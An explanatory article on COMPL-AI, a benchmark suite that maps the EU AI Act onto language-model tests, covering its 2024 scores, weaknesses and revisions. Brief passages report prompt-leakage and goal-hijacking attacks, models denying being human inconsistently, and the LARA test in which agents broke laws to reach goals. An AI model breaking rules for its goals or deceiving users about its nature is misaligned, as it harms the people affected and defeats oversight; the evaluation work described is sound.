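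The team made an indirect argument that a provider whose system lacks corrigibility risks having it reclassified as high-risk and facing stricter rules. But the Commission amends the high-risk list by type of use, so one provider's more corrigible model would probably make little difference. The team had no benchmark for corrigibility because the term lacks a clear technical definition and any result would depend heavily on the rest of the system.

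Explainability has a firmer basis in Article 13, which requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, "where applicable", any features that help explain its output. The team found no adequate tool for explaining what a language model writes and no rigorous way to measure how explainable a model is. Models will explain their output when asked, but those explanations are often unreliable. The team left the requirement without a score and called for more research.

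COMPL-AI also interprets the Act loosely in its robustness tests. It cites Article 55, which requires adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, as support for testing whether typos and dialect lower a model's score on a multiple-choice exam. Article 15, which requires resilience to errors, is a closer match.

### The 2024 results

The team tested nine models with downloadable weights and three closed ones, using up to 23 benchmarks. All twelve models are now several generations old. Overall scores ranged from 0.72, for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, to 0.84, for GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives the overall scores and some requirement scores for seven models.

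| Model | Overall | Capabilities | Robustness | Cyberattack resilience | Interpretability | AI disclosure | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.80 | not run | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Yi-34B | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
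| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 Turbo's result shows how the averaging works. Its transparency score is the mean of capabilities (0.89), interpretability (0.98), disclosure of AI presence (0.97) and traceability (0):

(0.89 + 0.98 + 0.97 + 0) / 4 = 0.71

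The overall score is the mean of the five principles, in the order robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness and diversity, and well-being:

(0.83 + 1.00 + 0.71 + 0.68 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.84

Every model scored zero for traceability. None of the closed models offered a watermark that the team could test. The open models scored zero automatically, because current schemes add the watermark through software separate from the model. The team concluded that the models did not comply with Article 50(2), though that duty did not yet apply in 2024.

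Without the zero, GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score rises to 0.95 and its overall score to 0.89. Claude 3 Opus's overall score also rises to 0.89, which erases GPT-4 Turbo's lead. The team could not run the interpretability tests on Claude, so the zero counted for a third of Claude's transparency score and a quarter of GPT-4 Turbo's.

Missing tests distort the robustness comparison too. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 and Claude 0.81, but the team ran all five robustness benchmarks on GPT-4 Turbo and only two on Claude. On those two, GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.83 and Claude 0.82. For capabilities, the team copied some of the closed models' results from their makers' reports or from public evaluations.

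The researchers used simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements, but grouping the requirements by principle gives them different weights. Harmful content is the only scored requirement under its principle, so it makes up 20% of the overall score, whereas cyberattack resilience makes up 10% and interpretability usually 5%. The team also averaged all the requirements directly, which changes the order of some models. Yi-34B leads Mixtral 0.75 to 0.74 when scores are grouped by principle but trails it 0.68 to 0.69 when the requirements are averaged directly.

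### What the numbers measure

The same score can mean very different things on different benchmarks. One robustness test uses 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. It makes ten kinds of change to the questions, including typos, and divides the model's accuracy after the changes by its accuracy before them. Llama 2-7B answered only 47% of the full set of MMLU questions correctly, but it scored 0.96 on this test because the changes barely reduced its accuracy.

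In another test, the model forecasts quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who will have climbed Everest by each of five dates. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between the forecasts and the dates. Forecasts uncorrelated with the dates therefore score 0.5, and Llama 2-13B's score of 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.14.

The three smallest older models had the lowest robustness scores, and the team concluded that small models are not robust. The gap came mostly from tests in which a small edit reverses the right answer. One test gives the model a film review with its correct label, positive or negative, and then a slightly altered review with the opposite sentiment to label. Mistral-7B labelled 12% of the altered reviews correctly. Random guessing would get about half right, so the model probably often repeated the first review's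 label.

#### Near-perfect scores for privacy, copyright and harmful content

All twelve models scored 1.00 for privacy and at least 0.98 for copyright. The privacy test gives the model a person's name and checks whether it supplies their email address. The copyright test gives it the start of a passage from a book and compares its continuation with the original. Both use material from the Pile, a public collection of text that many open models trained on. The team did not know what most of the tested models had trained on, so the tests checked for a few books and addresses that a model might never have seen. The team described the tests as largely ineffective.

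The tests also cover only a small part of the law. Article 53 requires providers to have a copyright policy that respects rights holders' opt-outs, and a model's output can't show whether its provider has one. The privacy test doesn't cover the inferences that Staab and colleagues studied.

Scores for harmful content were also high, at 0.96 to 0.99, which the team credited to the safety training that chatbots receive. In part of this test, the model is asked for things like instructions on stealing someone's identity. A program then rates the response for toxic language without checking whether the model refused, so a model that politely gave the instructions could still score well.

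The privacy and well-being principles together make up 40% of the overall score. Nearly every model gets full marks on them, so they add about 0.39 to each total and make the models look more alike than they are. Most of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral-7B comes from robustness and safety, where GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.83 and Mistral-7B scored 0.40.

#### Low scores for fairness

Fairness scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.63, and the team called fairness one of the hardest problems in developing language models. The low averages come almost entirely from the film recommendation benchmark, where the models scored between 0.02 and 0.41. They scored between 0.68 and 1.00 on the other benchmark, which tests predictions of whether a person earns more than a certain amount.

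In the film test, the model recommends 20 films from a given director, first for a neutrally described user and then for one with an added detail, such as a religion. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number of different films across the two lists. If the lists share 15 films, the score is 15/25, or 0.6. For each of eight attributes, COMPL-AI keeps the result for the group whose recommendations changed most, then averages the eight results.

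This standard is severe and penalises some harmless behaviour. The attributes include age, country and occupation, so a model loses marks for suggesting different films to a child and an adult. A model also loses marks if its recommendations vary at random.

The income test has the opposite problem. It compares results for men and women but doesn't measure whether the predictions are accurate, so a model that put everyone in the same income bracket would score 1.00. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on income and 0.02 on films, so its average of 0.51 is far from both scores.

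#### Capable models with low scores elsewhere

Qwen1.5-72B had the second-best capabilities score among the open models, but the lowest of all for fairness and interpretability. Its interpretability score was low largely because of the emoji puzzles, on which its calibration score was 0.43. Mixtral-8x7B had the third-best capabilities score among the open models, but the second-lowest score for cyberattack resilience, 0.32. According to the team, this is because developers concentrate on knowledge and coding, and progress there does not automatically bring the other qualities the Act requires.

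The results support this for some requirements more than others. The two most capable models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, also had the best scores for robustness and cyberattack resilience. Scores for disclosure of AI presence followed capability much less closely. GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly denied being human in 59% of cases and Yi-34B in 36%, while the much less capable Llama 2-13B always did so. A company could probably make up for a model's low disclosure score in its product, since an on-screen notice can satisfy Article 50(1).

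### Why the team said no model complied

The COMPL-AI team concluded that none of the twelve models fully complied with the Act, mainly because providers had published too little about their training data and methods. The team judged that no popular model met even the non-technical requirements. It added that nobody could then develop a high-risk system on top of such a model, which would keep these models out of fields such as education unless reporting improved.

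The verdict was premature as a statement about legal duties, because none of the Act's duties for these models applied yet in October 2024. A lack of public information is also weak evidence, since a provider may show some documents only to regulators or business customers. The team accepted that providers might be able to show greater compliance by giving regulators unpublished information.

The researchers wrote that, without official standards, they could not draw firm conclusions about compliance from the scores. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that they proposed no pass marks. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.84 therefore does not mean that it met 84% of the law's requirements.

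The team said it intended COMPL-AI to help providers assess their own models, not to create a public ranking. It chose to cover many requirements with a few benchmarks each, and recommended deeper testing of individual requirements as the next step. It also asked for official standards to define what each requirement means, how to test it and how to judge the result against the Act. It offered its own mapping as a starting point for that work, including the drafting of the Code of Practice.

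## How COMPL-AI was received, criticised and revised

The three organisations released COMPL-AI on 16 October 2024. In LatticeFlow AI's announcement (2024), European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier welcomed the study and its platform as "a first step in translating the EU AI Act into technical requirements" and said it would help providers implement the Act. He did not endorse the team's interpretation of any article or suggest that a good score would count as evidence of compliance.

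This support had limits. Reuters reported in *Exclusive-EU AI Act checker reveals Big Tech's compliance pitfalls* that the Commission had known about the tool throughout its development but cannot verify external tools. According to *VERA* (2026), a later paper on a dashboard for assessing language models under the Act, COMPL-AI has no EU funding and is not part of the official standards, and its authors say it is not official auditing software.

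LatticeFlow AI's marketing has since made the support sound stronger. On its page *Turn Regulations into Evidence-Based Compliance*, the company describes COMPL-AI as "Welcomed by the EU AI Office", the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI models, but the statement at the launch came from a press spokesperson.

Of the companies whose models the team tested, Meta and Mistral declined to comment to Reuters, and Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond. Petar Tsankov, LatticeFlow AI's chief executive, called the results positive overall and said they gave developers a roadmap for adjusting their models to the Act. The research paper, however, concluded that none of the twelve models fully complied.

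### Press figures that differ from the paper

Only some of the numbers in the press match the research paper. For discriminatory output, Reuters reported scores of 0.46 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.37 for Qwen1.5-72B, the same as the paper's fairness scores. The newer GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.50.

The overall scores differ between sources. Reuters put Claude 3 Opus first with 0.89, while the COMPL-AI paper gives it 0.82 and puts GPT-4 Turbo first with 0.84. *Does Your Model Comply With the AI Act?* lists both models at 0.89 and notes that the totals in COMPL-AI's online reports don't match those in the COMPL-AI paper, but doesn't explain why.

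The likely reason is that the public leaderboard left out the watermark test, the only requirement that every model failed, each scoring zero. Without it, both models' totals in the paper rise to 0.89, and the two lowest totals, for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B, rise from 0.72 to 0.76. The omission would also explain why Reuters reported that models from Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral all averaged 0.75 or more.

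Reuters reported "prompt hijacking" scores of 0.42 for Llama 2-13B and 0.38 for Mixtral-8x7B. The paper's scores for cyberattack resilience are 0.39 and 0.32, but each is an average of two benchmarks, so the Reuters figures may come from only one of them.

Reuters also wrote that companies breaking the Act face fines of €35 million or 7% of global turnover. That is the maximum for prohibited practices, which COMPL-AI does not test. The maximum for breaching the duties for high-risk AI systems is €15 million or 3%.

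The launch announcement advertised 27 benchmarks, but the team ran at most 23 on the twelve models in the paper, partly because some tests require access to the training data. The announcement also listed Google among the companies whose models the team had evaluated. The paper includes no Google model, although the online leaderboard had Gemma-2-9B in last place, with a score of 0.72.

### Tests of DeepSeek models

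In February 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention, LatticeFlow AI used COMPL-AI to test two distilled versions of it, which are smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers. DeepSeek had built one on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. According to INSAIT, both had nearly 400,000 downloads.

LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models* (2025) reported that the two DeepSeek models ranked last for cybersecurity on the leaderboard. They were worse than the models they were built on at resisting goal hijacking, where an attacker gets a model to do something other than its assigned task, and prompt leakage, where a model reveals confidential instructions. They also showed significantly more bias than those models but produced less toxic content.

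The comparison with the original models is more informative than the ranking because it holds model size and design constant. It suggests that DeepSeek's additional training made the models easier to attack. But the results do not show how the full R1 model would have performed, and the announcement gives no scores, so readers cannot judge how large the differences are.

Some of the publicity also went beyond what the tests measure. Tsankov listed censorship among the "critical gaps", but none of COMPL-AI's eighteen requirements covers it. INSAIT warned that the models' bias could promote misinformation, which the bias benchmarks do not measure.

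### No visible influence on the official rules

The team had offered its interpretation as a starting point for the Code of Practice. There is no public evidence that the drafters used it, though they may have read it without citing it. There is no sign of it in the technical standards either.

The European Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way for GPAI providers to demonstrate compliance, but the Code's objectives state that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A score from an unofficial test carries even less legal weight.

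COMPL-AI has had more influence on other researchers. One group used the framework's list of relevant articles as the starting point for a study of compliance tools, including COMPL-AI.

### How it compares with other compliance checkers

That study is *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, by Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026). They searched for tools as a software developer might, found 45, and selected 12 that were publicly available, reasonably popular and based on the final text of the Act. Eight of the 12 are questionnaires in which the user answers questions about what an AI system does and gets its probable legal category, and two are chatbots.

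The remaining two, COMPL-AI and AI Compliance Verifier, examine technical evidence. AI Compliance Verifier compares a model's documentation with checklists derived from the Act. COMPL-AI is the only one of the twelve that bases its score on benchmark results.

Tao and colleagues checked which of 18 articles each tool covers. The table shows the results for the main duties for high-risk systems and the two articles that determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk.

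| Article | Subject | COMPL-AI | Checkers covering it, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Prohibited practices | No | 10 |
| 6 | High-risk classification | No | 10 |
| 9 | Risk management | Yes | 5 |
| 10 | Data governance | Yes | 5 |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Yes | 5 |
| 12 | Record-keeping | No | 4 |
| 13 | Transparency for deployers | Yes | 5 |
| 14 | Human oversight | Yes | 5 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Yes | 4 |

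COMPL-AI's main strength is testing language models, the area where most of the questionnaires are weakest. A company with a program that screens job applications could use a questionnaire to find out that the program is high-risk, then use COMPL-AI to test the language model inside it. The company would still need other ways to check the program's logs, its human oversight and much else.

A tool can count as covering an article in this table without testing the whole duty. COMPL-AI counts as covering Article 14, but its only related tests measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It reuses results from other tests for risk management and provides a form for technical documentation. Tao and colleagues also chose their 18 articles partly from COMPL-AI's list, which probably makes COMPL-AI's coverage look broader.

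They then ran six invented cases through the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The reports often used vague or conditional language and seldom told users exactly what to do next. The analysis did not include COMPL-AI, so these criticisms do not apply to it. Tao and colleagues criticise technical tools because people without technical knowledge struggle to use them and interpret the results.

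They advise companies to treat all the checkers as a first orientation, not as evidence of compliance. They warn that a reassuring result could otherwise lead a company to leave out safeguards the law requires.

### Risks that common benchmarks miss

COMPL-AI mostly uses benchmarks that other researchers created for other purposes. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi, Suriani and colleagues studied how well such benchmarks match the concerns behind the Code of Practice. They did not evaluate COMPL-AI, but its first version included three of the six benchmarks they examined: MMLU, TruthfulQA and BBQ (a test of social bias).

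The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions. A language model classified each question by the capabilities and tendencies it could reveal, using categories from the Code such as helping with cyberattacks or discriminating against a group. The researchers checked the model's classifications against human judgements on a sample of 597 questions.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and another 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own.

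That last result is not surprising, because these benchmarks mostly consist of exam-style questions, and a model's ability to copy itself is hard to test that way. A provider could do well on all six benchmarks and still have no evidence about some of the most serious risks in the Code. Suitable tests may exist elsewhere, since six benchmarks are a small sample.

In May 2026, Aithos' *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* introduced LARA, a test of AI agents that covers some of the law COMPL-AI leaves out. LARA puts a model in a simulated workplace where it can reach its goal only by breaking a particular legal rule. The twelve models tested obeyed the law in 7% to 54% of cases on average. According to the LessWrong version of the announcement, they violated the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on inferring employees' emotions at work, in 80% of the relevant runs.

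These rates are far below COMPL-AI's scores, but LARA deliberately gives the model a goal that conflicts with the law, which COMPL-AI's tests hardly ever do. LARA's results therefore do not show how often agents would break the law in ordinary use.

### Setting a pass mark

COMPL-AI has no pass marks. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) suggest that companies set their own thresholds and record their reasons. Their framework contains 43 automatic pass-or-fail checks, which run before a company releases a new version of its product and while the product is in use.

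For robustness, the required pass rate is

τ<sub>deploy</sub> = max(τ<sub>floor</sub>, τ<sub>baseline</sub> − δ)

Here τ<sub>baseline</sub> is the level the provider claims in its documentation, δ is the largest drop it will accept, and τ<sub>floor</sub> is a minimum based on the state of the art. Suppose a provider claims that its system resists 95% of attacks, accepts a drop of 3 percentage points and sets a floor of 90%. The system must then resist at least 92%. If the provider accepted a drop of 10 points, the floor of 90% would apply, because 95% minus 10 points is only 85%.

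An auditor can see and challenge each number in the formula, which is not possible with a score of 0.77 alone. But a provider that makes only modest claims about its system still gets a lower threshold, and no official standard yet sets a minimum.

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on two business systems. One was a financial advice chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day using 84,000 documents. The framework found the same eight problems as a manual expert audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. In one test, attackers extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions in 23% of attempts.

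Another problem was that the company rebuilt the document collection every week without reassessing the risks. After three rebuilds, the share of answers containing invented information had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%. The model itself had not changed, so testing it alone with COMPL-AI would have missed the increase.

Their fairness test also avoids a weakness of COMPL-AI's film-recommendation test, in which random variation lowers the score. Their test changes a detail about the user, such as age or income, and measures eight features of the answers, including how cautious they are. The system fails only if a difference is statistically significant, but a company that tests a system with too few questions is less likely to detect a real difference.

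The evidence for the framework comes only from these two systems, and the results depend on Paul and Nandy's own interpretation of the Act. They also assumed the old August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems.

### The second version

The COMPL-AI team at ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI has been rebuilding its test suite. In March 2026, the project's GitHub page described the update as still in progress. The new version runs on Inspect, open-source testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Users can run the tests on their own computers or through a company's online service, then read each question and answer in a log.

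Scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. In some multiple-choice tests, for example, the first version used the probability the model assigned to each option, while the second has the model write out an answer, which is closer to how people use models. A model's score could therefore change because of the new method alone.

The table compares the tests in the two versions.

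| Requirement | First version | March 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, HumanEval | MMLU-Pro, ARC, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, IFBench, INCLUDE, LiveBench coding, SWE-bench Verified |
| Robustness | Five tests, one based on MMLU | Five similar tests, one based on MMLU-Pro |
| Cyberattack resilience | TensorTrust, LLM RuLES | Goal hijacking, LLM RuLES |
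| Interpretability | Two calibration tests | Two calibration tests |
| Bias | RedditBias, BBQ, BOLD | BBQ, BOLD |
| Discrimination | Income predictions, film recommendations | DecodingTrust, FaiRLLM (the same two benchmarks) |
| Disclosure of AI presence | Questions on whether the model is human | Listed as "human deception" |
| Societal alignment | Not a separate requirement | MASK, SimpleQA Verified, TruthfulQA |
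| Harmful content | RealToxicityPrompts, AdvBench | RealToxicityPrompts |
| Training data, copyright, privacy, watermarks | Tests for each | None |

Most of the new tests measure capabilities, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and repairing real software. They make the suite harder for current models, but the original paper had criticised developers for concentrating on capabilities at the expense of the Act's other requirements. The two discrimination benchmarks remain, despite their weaknesses.

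The missing privacy and copyright tests provided little useful information, and the team itself had called them largely ineffective. The lack of a watermark test matters more because the duty to mark AI-generated content now applies.

The team also plans to cover the Code of Practice's chapter on safety and security, which would address the gap that Prandi and colleagues found. None of the tests listed in March 2026 covers evading oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The closest addition is probably MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure. Prandi and colleagues also included Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions by experts, to see whether newer benchmarks matched the Code better, but it had no questions on those three subjects either.

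The March page announces no pass marks. It still lists human oversight among the six principles, but none of the tests falls under it.

The leaderboard has not kept up with new models. In September 2025, the files of LatticeFlow's *compl-ai-board* on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had not changed for nine months, so the results stored there dated from around the end of 2024 at the latest.

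SWE-bench Verified, one of the harder benchmarks, asks a model to fix faults in real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions, as Epoch AI reported in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The COMPL-AI list still included the benchmark a month later. Models may also have seen the AIME 2025 questions during training, since they come from a published mathematics competition and the answers are online.
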